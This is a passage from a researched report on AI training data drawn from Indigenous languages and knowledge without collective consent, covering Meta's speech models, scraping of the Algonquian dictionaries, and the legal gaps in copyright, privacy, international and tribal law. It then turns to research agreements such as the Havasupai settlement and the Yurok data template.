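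Chapters ran up to 43 minutes, too long for training, so the team used software to match the audio to the written text and cut it into verses of about 12 seconds each. To find bad matches, they trained a small speech recogniser on half of each language's verses, had it transcribe the other half, and discarded verses whose transcripts differed too much from the written text. About 44,700 hours remained. Meta then published the trained models for anyone to download.

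The people who read the scriptures had chosen to take part in something quite different. *MaSS*, a 2019 paper on an earlier dataset from the same source, reports that only native speakers took part in Faith Comes By Hearing's recordings. It also reports that the recordings have between one and twenty-five voices, and that some have background music, which the organisation added after talking to the community. Pratap and colleagues removed this music before training their speech synthesisers because it was noise for their purposes, although it was one of the few parts of the recording on which the community had been able to express a preference.

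In June 2026, the First Peoples' Cultural Council, a public body in British Columbia, published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* with the Endangered Languages Project and Pine. They accused Meta of scraping Faith Comes By Hearing's recordings in "apparent violation" of that organisation's terms. They said Meta had built speech synthesisers for four Indigenous languages in Canada without consulting any Indigenous communities or speakers, and had released them without the knowledge or permission of the people whose voices it used. The open licences, they argued, compounded the harm by letting others reuse the results.

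The claim about terms is hard to check from outside. Faith Comes By Hearing's *License* (2021) binds developers who use its programming interface, but Pratap and colleagues do not say whether they used that interface or downloaded the files another way. Their description of the data mentions no agreement with any of the three sources. Whether breaching such terms makes the copying unlawful is a separate question. The terms are not the main issue for collective consent, because even if Faith Comes By Hearing had approved every download, Meta would have had permission from a publisher in Albuquerque, not from the readers or the peoples whose languages they speak.

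Pratap and colleagues at Meta consulted Christian ethicists, who concluded that most Christians would not regard the New Testament as too sacred for machine learning. The researchers noted that this would not hold for every religious text, and that many others had trained models on Bible readings before them. Their discussion of ethics considers who might have a claim to the text, but not who might have a claim to the voices and languages.

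Meta's researchers justify the project by its benefits. Many languages may disappear by the end of the century, and the researchers argue that technology may be contributing to this by supporting only about a hundred languages. Their recogniser had less than half Whisper's word error rate across 54 languages and used far less labelled data. This could benefit a community that wants to transcribe its own archive, but it does not show whether the community would have agreed if Meta had asked.

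Asking for consent would have been a large undertaking. When Meta's researchers wanted to check whether the models produced too many religious words, they could not find speakers of most of the languages and had to rely on an automatic method. They consulted native speakers about some of the languages with the largest discrepancies, including Mongolian and Persian. A developer who cannot find anyone to check a list of words cannot obtain a people's decision about the use of their language. This is a good reason to add languages more slowly, but the researchers wanted to cover as many as possible.

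Speech synthesis raises a further problem because it reproduces a voice. Nearly all the recordings had a single reader, which Pratap and colleagues considered an advantage, and they used one recording for each dialect or script to avoid adding speakers. The synthesiser is therefore likely to sound like one particular person, who may be easy to recognise in a small community. Pine and the two organisations report that Indigenous communities worry about tools that impersonate their members, especially those who have died.

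Speakers also did not check the quality of most of these voices. The team assessed all 1,107 languages by running the synthetic speech through recognisers trained on the same New Testament recordings. 85% of the synthesisers passed, meaning the recogniser got no more than one character in twenty wrong. A recogniser can accurately transcribe speech that a fluent elder would find unnatural, and learners of an endangered language may know few elders whose speech they can compare it with.

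Meta has since gathered some of its data differently. For Omnilingual ASR, a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages released in November 2025, it worked with local organisations that recruited and paid native speakers to make new recordings. Those speakers could refuse, but paying individuals does not amount to collective consent, and Meta again released the models openly.

### Three requests to the Algonquian dictionaries

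Researchers with much smaller budgets also copy Indigenous data without permission. The Algonquian Dictionaries and Language Resources project at Carleton University has worked with speakers of Algonquian languages in Canada for more than twenty years. It supports twelve dictionaries, verb guides, and an atlas with more than 25,000 sound files from 58 communities. The public can search all of this for free, but the underlying databases are on secure servers in Canada, and each language group has separate access to its own. In 2023, the project dealt with three outside parties that wanted its data.

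By March 2023, a computer science professor who studied machine translation had approached Indigenous organisations and scholars working on one of the languages in an online dictionary. They had replied that they were not interested in AI or machine translation at the time. That month, the professor's students asked the dictionary's editors for the data files and full access to the databases. The editors told the students they needed the language group's permission. The team went ahead without it and extracted all the dictionary's example sentences in three languages, which the site did not offer to the public as a set. They trained translation models on the sentences and presented the results at a conference in October.

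The team's paper cited the dictionary as its source and described the work as a collaboration with the Indigenous group. One of the dictionary's Indigenous editors happened to be in the audience. The Indigenous organisations and the dictionary's four editors then sent a joint letter demanding that the team delete the data from every repository, corpus and backup, and stop calling the project a collaboration. They also reminded the team of the OCAP principles. Deleting the files would not by itself remove what the models had learned from them.

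This is the clearest case of the three because the researchers knew they needed permission and knew the people concerned had already declined to take part. The group might never have found out if the editor had gone to a different talk.

The second problem arose when an Indigenous institution hired a web design company to improve the look of a database of oral stories. The person who signed the contract did not know how the database worked. The company scraped the audio, video and text in three languages from the public site instead of asking for the original files. It rebuilt the database with many mistakes and put this second copy on a commercial server whose terms nobody involved could establish. It charged a large sum, perhaps ten times what a proper update would have cost. There is no evidence that anyone trained a model on the stories.

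The third party was a team of linguists at a European university who were using AI to study how word forms change. Most of their research had covered Indo-European languages, and they wanted to include Algonquian languages to make it less biased. They asked whether they could have the data as files, whether the project would mind if they scraped the site instead, and whether they could later archive the results in an open format. After several exchanges, they drew up a restrictive agreement that respected OCAP and submitted it to the Indigenous group. The group declined, largely because of what the professor's team had done. The linguists accepted the decision and left Algonquian languages out of their study.

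So the researchers who asked received nothing, while others ignored a refusal and ended up with a dataset and a conference paper. The incidents also reduced public access. The project stopped work on search optimisation, open-source releases and tools that would have let other software use its data. It posted notices prohibiting all scraping. An earlier version had prohibited scraping "without permission", but the staff soon realised they did not have time to handle the requests.

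### Documented use and suspicion

Running Wolf, a Native American AI ethicist, told Context that some large datasets contain Indigenous data "with unexplained origins". Most developers do not publish a list of what they trained on, and the evidence about these developers is weaker than the evidence about Whisper, Meta's models or the professor's experiments. If a people's dictionary was online and a chatbot can write in their language, they may reasonably suspect that the chatbot learned from the dictionary. But it could have learned the same words from a Bible translation, a government leaflet or someone else's copy of the dictionary.

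After Meta released speech models for Indigenous languages in Canada, the Algonquian project considered it likely that developers had taken or would take its sound files for similar work. The worry was sensible, since thousands of recordings were on public pages. But Pratap and colleagues identify the New Testament readings as the source of the paired speech and text for the models Meta had just released. A model's ability to speak a language shows that it learned from some recordings of that language, but not which ones.

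Text can also be labelled as an Indigenous language when it isn't in one. In late 2023, a social service in Quebec's prison system asked the project for help with a text in Cree syllabics, the script in which many Cree communities write. The text was actually French that someone had put through the project's script converter, thinking it was a translation tool. The linguist who answered the request did not know how long the service had been producing such messages for Cree and Naskapi prisoners. If the service posted one online, a crawler could copy it, and a filter that identified languages by script would count it as Cree. A developer who used such labels to decide whom to ask for permission would contact the Cree about a French message, and might never contact the Passamaquoddy if their song was filed under another language.

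## What the law protects and what it leaves open

The editors of the Algonquian dictionaries cited OCAP when they told a university team to delete the sentences it had extracted. OCAP is not a law, and it binds only people who have agreed to follow it or whose funders require it. If the team had refused and the editors had sued, a judge would have looked at who held copyright in the sentences and whether anyone had broken a contract, and might have given little weight to the language group's earlier refusal.

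### Copyright protects authors and recordists

Copyright lets the author of an original work stop others from copying it, usually until 50 or 70 years after the author's death. Many countries protect a work only once someone has fixed it, for instance by writing it down. A centuries-old song has no author to claim copyright, and nobody had fixed it until a collector recorded it.

The collector may hold a separate right in the recording, because laws such as New Zealand's Copyright Act 1994 treat whoever made the arrangements for a recording as its author. In the United States, rights in an unpublished recording from before 1972 can last until February 2067, even if it was made in 1890. The Passamaquoddy cylinders might therefore still have an owner who could object to copying, but the tribe would have to show that the rights had passed to it rather than to the collector's successors or the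 museum.

Copyright protects a dictionary better, because whoever wrote the definitions and example sentences generally owns the rights to them. The Algonquian editors may well have had a copyright claim as authors. The language group would have had one only if it had written the sentences or acquired the rights to them.

In *Bulun Bulun v R & T Textiles* (1998), an Australian court came closer to recognising a people's own interest. A company had imported fabric that copied a painting by John Bulun Bulun, a Ganalbingu artist. Another Ganalbingu man sued alongside him, arguing that the painting embodied the clan's sacred knowledge and that the clan therefore had a share in the copyright. The judge rejected this because the Copyright Act gives copyright to the author. But he held that the artist owed the clan a duty not to exploit the painting in ways clan law forbids, and to act against anyone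 who copied it. If the artist did nothing, the clan might be able to sue in its own right. On this reasoning, a community could perhaps stop a member from licensing a sacred image to an AI developer, but it would normally have to rely on the artist to act against anyone who scraped the image.

Copyright also does not protect artistic styles. At a United Nations panel in July 2026, the Kimberley Aboriginal Women's Council, from north-western Australia, complained that AI systems were copying sacred symbols and traditional artistic styles, and that others were selling the results. A picture that imitates these symbols or styles infringes copyright only if it reproduces a substantial part of a particular protected work.

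The law of confidence may protect secret knowledge better than copyright does. In 1940, Pitjantjatjara men in central Australia told the anthropologist Charles Mountford about sacred matters that their women and children were not allowed to know. He published them in a book in 1976, and in *Foster v Mountford* the Northern Territory's Supreme Court stopped the book's sale there because the men had told him in confidence. Their case did not depend on authorship or an unexpired copyright, but they had to show that the information was still secret and that Mountford knew he should keep it secret. A developer whose crawler found the same material on an open web page could dispute both points.

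### Privacy law protects identifiable individuals

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, Canada's federal privacy statute and New Zealand's Privacy Act 2020 all define personal information as information about an identifiable individual. A living speaker whose voice is in a training set may have a good claim under these laws, since a voice can identify someone. European law also gives extra protection to data that reveal a person's ethnic origin or religious beliefs. But the speaker can complain only about the use of their own voice, not the use of the language.

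The claim also largely ends when the speaker dies. The EU regulation does not cover the dead, and New Zealand's Act mostly does not either. This leaves out many of the recordings that communities value most, such as Te Hiku Media's recordings of people born in the late nineteenth century.

Lawmakers can make some room for collective interests within this framework. A 2025 code from New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner requires organisations to weigh the cultural effects on Māori before they use facial recognition or similar biometric systems. Supermarket systems had already misidentified Māori shoppers, according to the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. But the code gives iwi no veto, and it covers systems that recognise or classify people, not the training of language models.

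### Whether developers may train on copyrighted work

American developers rely on fair use, a defence that lets people copy copyrighted work for some purposes without permission. A judge considers the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original.

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco applied this test to language models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training on books was fair use because it served a very different purpose from reading them. He held that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use, and Anthropic later settled that part of the case. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but only because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm. He thought training without permission would be unlawful in many cases, since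 a model can flood the market with competing work. In Delaware that February, Stephanos Bibas had rejected fair use in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, where a company had copied a publisher's summaries of legal points to build a rival research tool. All three are trial court decisions, which other courts need not follow.

The market test in fair use is a poor fit for Indigenous material. A people that has never sold a ceremonial song cannot show lost sales, and neither can the editors of a free dictionary. If a company trained on the Algonquian dictionaries to sell a competing dictionary, its position would be closer to that of Ross, and the editors would have a stronger case. The editors would also have to register an American work before suing over it, which is tedious for a small project with thousands of recordings. If nobody holds copyright in the material, the developer doesn't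 need a fair use defence.

Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis of large collections), unless the rights holder has expressly opted out. For online material, the opt-out should be machine-readable. Article 3 has a separate exception for scientific research by research organisations and heritage institutions, and rights holders cannot opt out of it.

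An opt-out falls far short of free, prior and informed consent, because silence counts as permission and only the copyright holder can refuse. If a museum holds the rights to a recording of a Sámi singer, the museum decides whether to opt out, and once those rights expire, nobody can.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers who put new general-purpose models on the European market to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training content. This partly addresses the question Māori technologists asked OpenAI about where its recordings came from. But the official template requires developers to list only the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken, and small companies can list fewer. Sites in Indigenous languages are usually tiny by web standards, so a community could read the whole summary without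 learning whether a developer had copied its site.

European judges have also disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it learned from. In November 2025, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised by a model were copies, in a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA against OpenAI. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. The question matters to Indigenous communities because the weights often remain in circulation when the training files are private or gone.

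Australia rejected the European approach in October 2025, when its Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled out a text and data mining exception that the government's Productivity Commission had raised as an option. Developers who train in Australia therefore generally need a licence for protected work. The decision helps Aboriginal artists and writers who hold copyright, but not communities whose songs are out of copyright. It also doesn't stop developers from training elsewhere. In the London case, the photo agency Getty Images had to drop its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain.

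Canada's position is less clear. Its Copyright Act allows fair dealing for listed purposes such as research and private study, and by the end of 2025 no court had settled whether commercial training qualifies. The government consulted on a data-mining exception in 2023 without adding one. In November 2025, an Ontario court rejected OpenAI's argument that it could not hear a case brought against the company by Canadian news publishers. In summer 2026, the federal government launched its AI for All strategy, which Canada's delegate to the United Nations panel said would guide new legislation. Noelani Arista, a Hawaiian historian at McGill University, told the same panel that neither Canada nor the United States had a central framework regulating Indigenous data sovereignty, and that the standards nonprofits had written in its place were not strictly binding.

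### New Zealand and the Wai 262 claim

New Zealand has considered collective rights in knowledge for longer than most countries. In 1991, six claimants brought the Wai 262 claim to the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates claims that the Crown has breached its 1840 treaty with Māori. Te Puni Kōkiri's *Wai 262 Te Pae Tawhiti* explains that the claim covered native plants and animals, mātauranga Māori (Māori knowledge), carving, symbols and designs, and that the inquiry examined more than 20 government agencies. The inquiry took 20 years. Several of the claimants and a presiding officer died before it ended, according to RNZ's *28m fund to safeguard Māori intellectual cultural rights only a step*.

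In its 2011 report, *Ko Aotearoa Tēnei*, the Tribunal proposed a commission to hear objections to the use of Māori works and knowledge, rather than Māori ownership of all this knowledge. Anyone could object to offensive public uses. Kaitiaki, the guardians of a particular work, could also object to commercial uses, and the commission could require the user to consult them or, in some cases, get their consent. If a company had trained a commercial voice model on an iwi's chants, such a commission could have heard the iwi's complaint without asking who the author was or when they died.

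The Tribunal's recommendations generally do not bind the government, which did not publish its first response until 2019. In June 2025, Te Puni Kōkiri, the Māori development ministry, still listed a partnership-based system for mātauranga Māori among its priorities and expected the work to take several more years.

New Zealand's Haka Ka Mate Attribution Act 2014 covers a single haka, *Ka Mate*, which the All Blacks made famous. Certain commercial and public uses must name its composer, Te Rauparaha, a chief of Ngāti Toa Rangatira. The Act shows that a statute can give a people a right over a work far too old for copyright. The right is weak, however, because Ngāti Toa can ask a court to confirm that someone should have given credit, but cannot use the Act to refuse permission or demand payment.

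New Zealand has no statute specifically about AI. In *Addressing barriers to AI uptake in New Zealand*, the business ministry, MBIE, considers that the government can update existing frameworks as needed. Data.govt.nz's *Māori data and AI guidance for business* advises companies to avoid training AI on Māori data without explicit permission, but the advice is not binding. In October 2025, Te Kāhui Raraunga, which works on data for iwi leaders, published a framework for protecting Māori data in AI. According to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025), the group could only urge government agencies to adopt it.

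The government has been trying to weaken some of the existing protection for official data. In February 2026 the cabinet decided to remove references to the treaty from six laws and weaken them in ten others, so that officials would only have to "take into account" the treaty, according to 1News' *Treaty clauses* (2026). The Data and Statistics Act 2022 is among the laws affected. In *Te Tinihanga o ngā Mātāpono* (2026), the Waitangi Tribunal counts Māori data among the interests the existing clauses protect. It found that the cabinet had breached treaty principles by deciding without consulting Māori, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Government rejects tribunal call to halt Treaty clause review* (2026). Ministers said they would go ahead anyway, though not before the November election. The change would affect what agencies do with official data but would have little direct effect on a foreign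 company scraping the web.

In *AI in New Zealand's Interests*, the opposition Labour Party promised a framework through which creators could control and be paid for the use of their copyright material in AI. It also promised to involve iwi and hapū in questions about the ownership, governance and use of Māori data. The framework would not cover material that copyright does not protect. Involving iwi and hapū could go further, but *AI on Our Terms*, from the Māori broadcaster Waatea News, notes that Labour's announcement contained no detailed rules on Māori data sovereignty or mātauranga Māori. Labour also said it would scrap the changes to the treaty clauses. The governing National Party wanted to keep its light-touch strategy and did not want a separate AI office, according to News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026).

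The New Zealand election did not settle which approach will prevail. Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) reported on 27 November that Prime Minister Christopher Luxon would need the centrist Opportunity Party's support to stay in office.

### International law and its limited force

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples by 143 votes to 4. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, but all four have since endorsed it. Article 11 requires states to provide redress, which may include restitution, for cultural, intellectual and spiritual property taken without free, prior and informed consent. But a General Assembly declaration does not bind states as a treaty does, though some of its articles may restate binding law. An Indigenous people also cannot sue a company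 under it.

National law can give the Declaration more force. A 2021 Act commits Canada's federal government to bringing its laws into line with the Declaration, and the Supreme Court of Canada held in 2024 that the Act had made the Declaration part of Canadian law. The duties fall on the government, so a First Nation has a better argument against a department that gives the First Nation's data to a developer than against the developer. Councillor Anne Dennis of the New South Wales Aboriginal Land Council told the July 2026 panel that the Declaration has never become part of Australian law and that officials treat it largely as a set of guiding principles.

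An older treaty, the International Labour Organization's Convention 169, does bind the 24 states that have ratified it. They include Norway and Mexico but none of the four that voted against the Declaration. The convention requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples when considering laws or administrative measures, but it doesn't require the same of a company planning a web crawl.

In May 2024, members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) adopted the newest treaty in this area, which concerns patents. If an invention is based on traditional knowledge associated with genetic resources, such as the medicinal use of a plant, the patent applicant must disclose which Indigenous people or local community provided the knowledge. The treaty takes effect once 15 states have joined. It does not require the applicant to have asked their permission. The Expert Mechanism notes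 that it also has no provision on sharing benefits, though its members can revisit this in a later review. A state can cancel a patent for failure to disclose the source only if there was fraud.

AI makes this duty easier to escape, because an applicant who doesn't know the source only has to declare that. If a chemist asks a language model which plants might reduce inflammation, and the answer comes from a healer's account in a scanned field report, the chemist may not know whose knowledge it is. The treaty does not cover songs, stories or languages. WIPO's members have negotiated over traditional knowledge and cultural expressions since 2001 but have not agreed on a treaty that protects them directly.

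In its draft study of May 2025, the Expert Mechanism calls for strict regulations that would require AI systems to recognise and accommodate Indigenous data. The attached Advice No. 18 recommends that states protect Indigenous data sovereignty through "bespoke laws, policies and frameworks" and that private companies recognise it. It also advises states and international organisations to hold AI producers and users accountable for violating intellectual property rights, and encourages states to consider joining the WIPO treaty. The recommendation for bespoke laws matters most because accountability under existing intellectual property law would close none of the gaps. But these recommendations are only advice, and the Expert Mechanism cannot hear cases or impose fines.

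### What states and Indigenous bodies told the 2026 panel

By July 2026, when the Expert Mechanism held its panel on AI in Geneva, many governments were willing to use the movement's language. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, Australia's representative said Indigenous peoples have the right to govern the collection and use of data about their communities, languages and knowledge. Canada's representative went further and said Indigenous data sovereignty must cover algorithms and systems as well as data. Norway said AI governance must respect that sovereignty, and the European Union supported free, prior and informed consent and Indigenous data governance.

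None of these four announced a rule requiring developers to obtain a people's consent before training. Mexico came closest to describing legislation. Its constitution has recognised Indigenous peoples as holders of rights with legal personality since 2024, which could at least help establish who may sue. Its government was drafting a general law on which it would consult 16,728 communities, though the parts its delegate described concerned community media, technology and training. New Zealand's delegate talked about the growth of the Māori economy and did not mention consent or data sovereignty. Neither the United States government nor any of the large AI developers spoke.

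Indigenous speakers mostly asked for power over decisions. Maren Nystad Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway wanted real influence over how others collect and use data on Sámi languages and culture, and warned that European rules without safeguards could become barriers for Indigenous peoples. The Inuit Circumpolar Council said the use of AI must have Indigenous peoples' free, prior and informed consent. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus' *EMRIP19* (2026) says that clicking a box cannot amount to such consent, because many people have not read or understood the terms and decisions about collective knowledge belong to customary institutions. The Caucus asked the Expert Mechanism for guidance specifically on AI.

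Others wanted institutions with enforcement powers. A speaker for Action for Human Rights proposed a statutory Indigenous council with a veto over public-sector AI projects, and Vasily Nemechkin, a Russian legal scholar, called for an international complaints mechanism. These proposals address the gap more directly than another statement of principles would. Arista also said she had heard the term "data sovereignty" in many Indigenous projects but found little agreement on what it means, which is a problem for anyone drafting such a law.

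### How far a tribal nation's own law reaches

Tribes in the United States have their own governments and courts, and can pass their own laws treating songs or language recordings as collective property. Enforcing those laws against outsiders is harder. In *Montana v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that tribes generally lack civil authority over nonmembers, at least on land that non-Indians own, with two exceptions. A tribe may regulate outsiders who enter consensual relationships with it or its members, such as contracts. It may also regulate conduct that threatens its political integrity, economic security, health or welfare.

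A tribal court may have no jurisdiction over an AI developer in California. In the 1990s, the estate of the Lakota leader Crazy Horse sued the makers of Crazy Horse Malt Liquor in the Rosebud Sioux Tribal Court. In *Hornell Brewing v. Rosebud Sioux Tribal Court* (1998), a federal appeals court held that the tribal court had no jurisdiction because the brewers did not make or sell the drink on the reservation. The estate had pointed out that people on the reservation could see advertising on the internet, but the judges compared this to a national broadcast and did not regard it as a use of tribal land.

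A developer could make the same argument about a crawler that runs in a distant data centre. The tribe might reply that copying files from a server on its reservation is more like entering its land than broadcasting to it. *Lexington Insurance v. Smith* (2024) gives some support to a less physical view of jurisdiction. In that case, another federal appeals court let the Suquamish Tribe's court hear a claim against an insurer that had never been physically present on the reservation. But the insurer, unlike a scraper, had agreed to cover the tribe's property.

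A company that signs a contract with a tribe may bring itself under tribal law, while one that copies the tribe's website without asking may stay outside it. The second *Montana* exception seems unlikely to cover such copying, because in 2008 the Supreme Court described it as covering conduct that imperils the tribal community's subsistence. Even if a tribe won in its own court, it would usually need a state or federal court to recognise the judgment before it could collect from a company with no assets on the reservation.

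Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can make companies under US jurisdiction hand over data stored abroad. Tribal courts have no comparable power. Owens, a technology founder, pointed to this contrast at the July 2026 panel and described the American access as unchecked, although authorities need a warrant or similar order.

### Which claims have a court

A community with a grievance about training data would today have to fit it into one of the following claims.

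| Claim | Who could bring it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | The author, the recordist or whoever acquired their rights | Fair use in the United States, a missed opt-out in the EU, or expiry |
| Breach of confidence | People who shared secret knowledge on the understanding that it would stay secret | Showing that the material was still secret and the developer should have known |
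| Breach of contract | A party to the agreement | A scraper may never have agreed to anything |
| Breach of privacy | A living, identifiable person | It covers that person's data only |
| False claim of Native American origin, under the US Indian Arts and Crafts Act | A tribe, among others | It covers goods that someone sells, not training |
| Review of a government decision to release data | The people affected, where statute or treaty duties apply | It does not bind the company that received the data |

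Members of a people can also complain to the UN Human Rights Committee that a state has failed to protect their right to enjoy their culture. In 2022 the Committee upheld a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders that Australia had done too little to protect them from climate change. A complaint about scraping would be new, and the complainants would first have to try the national courts. The Committee could not order a company to do anything. The United States does not allow individuals to bring such complaints against it.

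Two grievances have no obvious court to hear them anywhere. The first arises when a developer trains a model on a people's language without asking them, and no particular recording gives anyone a copyright or privacy claim. The second arises when a model portrays a people falsely or demeaningly. Defamation law protects individuals and companies, but in many countries it provides no remedy for a statement about a large group unless the statement points to a particular member.

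New Zealand's judges might be the first to fill part of this gap. The Supreme Court has accepted that tikanga, or Māori customary law, can shape the common law, and in *Smith v Fonterra* (2024) it let a Māori landowner's climate case go to trial partly so that a court could consider tikanga. A claimant could argue that using a people's knowledge in breach of tikanga should be a new civil wrong. Even ordinary claims are hard to begin over the 1,381 hours of Māori recordings used to train Whisper. A broadcaster or teacher whose audio is among them might have a copyright case, but would first have to find out that OpenAI had used it.

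## How a community gives or refuses consent

A people can protect things that copyright and privacy law don't cover if it agrees on terms before handing over any data. In the United States, tribal nations often do this through tribal research agreements, which are contracts that specify how researchers may collect, use, share and keep data. The best-known reason for insisting on detailed terms is what happened to the Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people at the base of the Grand Canyon.

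### The Havasupai blood samples

In 1989 a member of the Havasupai Tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, to look into an apparent diabetes epidemic. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her that the Havasupai probably wouldn't be interested, but she applied almost immediately for a grant to study schizophrenia among them, and received it. This account comes from the Arizona Court of Appeals' decision in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), which took the facts in the light most favourable to the tribe because the court was only deciding whether the tribe's case could continue.

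Between 1990 and 1992 the researchers took blood from more than 200 people under two permissions that differed in scope. The tribal council had authorised research into a genetic link with diabetes, and the researchers mentioned only diabetes to the donors, according to *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*. But the consent form, quoted in *Perspective Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* (Credo and Ingram, 2021), allowed study of "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", which is broad enough to include schizophrenia.

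By late 1991 Markow had reported that Havasupai tribe members varied too little genetically for genes to explain the diabetes. Researchers in Arizona and elsewhere kept using the samples, producing at least four doctoral dissertations and various papers, some on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia. The migration research contradicted the Havasupai belief that their people originated in the Grand Canyon.

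The tribe found out more than ten years after the first blood draws. In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a tribal member, attended a student's dissertation defence and asked how he had obtained the donors' permission, but she did not get a clear answer. Two months later the tribe banished the university's professors and employees from its reservation, and in 2004 the tribe and 52 of its members sued.

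The Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) announced a settlement in April 2010 under which the tribe would get the samples back, along with an apology and joint projects in health and education. Forty-one members shared $700,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010). No trial tested whether the consent form covered the later research, and a federal judge had dismissed some of the claims before the settlement, so the case did not establish that broad consent is invalid. A tribe that wants to rule out such reuse has to put that in a contract.

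### A research agreement, clause by clause

The Yurok Tribe's *Sovereign Data, Sharing, and Security Agreement* is a template for research in the tribe's ancestral territory in northern California. The tribe wrote it for studies of rivers, fish and water management, and it does not mention AI. But it covers interviews and recordings, so one can work out what would happen if a developer signed it and trained a foundation model on that material.

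The agreement is between the tribe and one named organisation, and neither can transfer its obligations. To pass project data to a third party, the organisation needs the tribe's written approval and must get the recipient to sign an agreement with all the same material terms. If model weights count as project data, a developer who publishes them openly could not comply, because the people who download them do not sign an agreement.

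The Yurok Tribe owns all data and work product that anyone develops during the project, and it defines data to include software and "mathematical works", which probably covers a model's weights. A developer might accept this for a speech recogniser trained only on Yurok recordings, but no company would hand over a general-purpose model because a thousandth of its training data was Yurok. The developer and the tribe would need to agree beforehand on what the tribe controls in a model trained only partly on its data.

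Contributors can agree to training and still lose control of the model if they don't settle who will govern it. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) gives the example of 15 British choirs that consented to training on a dataset of their singing. The choirs do not decide who may adapt the resulting model or what happens to it after the exhibition it was made for.

The Yurok template has no clause on review by a tribal board, which many other tribes require. University ethics boards mainly consider risks to individual participants. Harding, Harper and colleagues (2011) argue in *Conducting Research with Tribal Communities* that tribal boards are not redundant, because they can spot harm to the tribe or its government that academics overlook. Their model agreement, between Oregon State University and the Confederated Tribes of the Umatilla Indian Reservation, lists risks and benefits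 for the community as well as for individuals.

A tribal board reviewing a foundation model would have to assess it before the developer had built it. The board could ask for a list of the other training data, the release plan and test results from the developer's previous model. It would probably have to apply rules written for blood samples and interviews. According to the University of Oklahoma's *AI in a Tribal Context* (2025), the university's tribal policy centre believed no tribal nation had yet adopted laws regulating AI, although the Cherokee Nation had signed an AI policy that August.

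The purpose clause names a project, describes it and gives its start and end dates. The agreement also rules out implied rights, so any secondary use needs new permission. Under these terms, Markow would have needed new permission from the tribe to study schizophrenia, and a linguist who had recorded interviews for a dictionary would need it to train a chatbot on them. The clause is much less useful when the project is a general-purpose model.

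The organisation must store the data on computers that it owns, maintains and physically holds. It cannot keep any copy outside the United States without the tribe's written consent. This rules out rented cloud servers, which many universities and AI companies use for training. A large technology company with its own data centres could comply more easily than a small linguistics department, even if the tribe trusted the department far more. NIH's *Considerations for Researchers Working with AI/AN Communities* suggests that the tribe itself or a trusted third party could manage the data instead.

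The tribe has 60 days to respond before the organisation discloses anything from the project, and only signed, written consent counts. Reviewers can read a journal article in that time, but not everything a model might produce. Fluent speakers could check a sample of the model's output and try to make it reveal restricted material. These checks could identify a bad model, but passing them would not prove that a model was safe to release.

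At the end, the organisation must return confidential information and return or destroy any copies, summaries and reports. The template does not specify whether this includes a model trained on them. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), treats the weights of a generative model trained on NIH's restricted genetic data as derivatives of that data. Researchers may share the model only with other approved users, and they may not keep it after the project closes. NIH describes this as a temporary pause while it prepares guidance. A tribe could adopt the same rule, and a university could comply by deleting a small model. But a company is unlikely to delete its main product over one community's recordings, so a tribe that wants the power to require deletion has to obtain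 it before pretraining begins.

A tribe would need to address two passages in the Yurok template before using it with an AI developer. One clause makes the duty of confidentiality permanent, but another ends the parties' obligations 36 months after the arrangement ends. The template also excludes anything in the public domain from confidential information, so a developer could argue that recordings already on an open website were never confidential.

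The Yurok agreement has strong enforcement terms. Yurok law governs it, the outside organisation accepts the jurisdiction of the Yurok Tribal Court, and the Tribal Council can end the arrangement whenever it decides that doing so is in the tribe's best interest. For most breaches, the tribe can only obtain an order requiring the organisation to comply with the contract. It can also obtain damages for unauthorised disclosure, which might include publishing model weights without permission.

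### Agreeing to uses that nobody can list

A developer of a general-purpose model cannot tell a community everything the model will be used for, so it is hard for the community to give informed consent. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) gives the example of a writer who agrees to let their work be used in training. Nobody can tell the writer how elements of their style will appear in future texts, because even the system's designers cannot predict it. A community that contributes recordings has the same problem, since the model might transcribe its archive, produce faulty textbooks or imitate an elder who has died.

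One response is to tell people about the uncertainty. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) recommends that consent forms for brain data stop referring vaguely to "future research" and instead disclose possible general-purpose pretraining and later fine-tuning for unknown purposes, which may be commercial. This is more honest, and a people can knowingly accept a risk. But a people that agrees to these terms is mostly agreeing to trust whoever makes the later decisions, so it should negotiate over who that will be.

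Older material is a simpler case because its contributors usually agreed to much narrower uses. The same paper advises developers to check the original terms and avoid datasets whose terms did not anticipate AI training, unless they get further authorisation or have a strong justification. India's data protection law has a similar rule for personal data. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), any new purpose, including model training, generally needs fresh consent.

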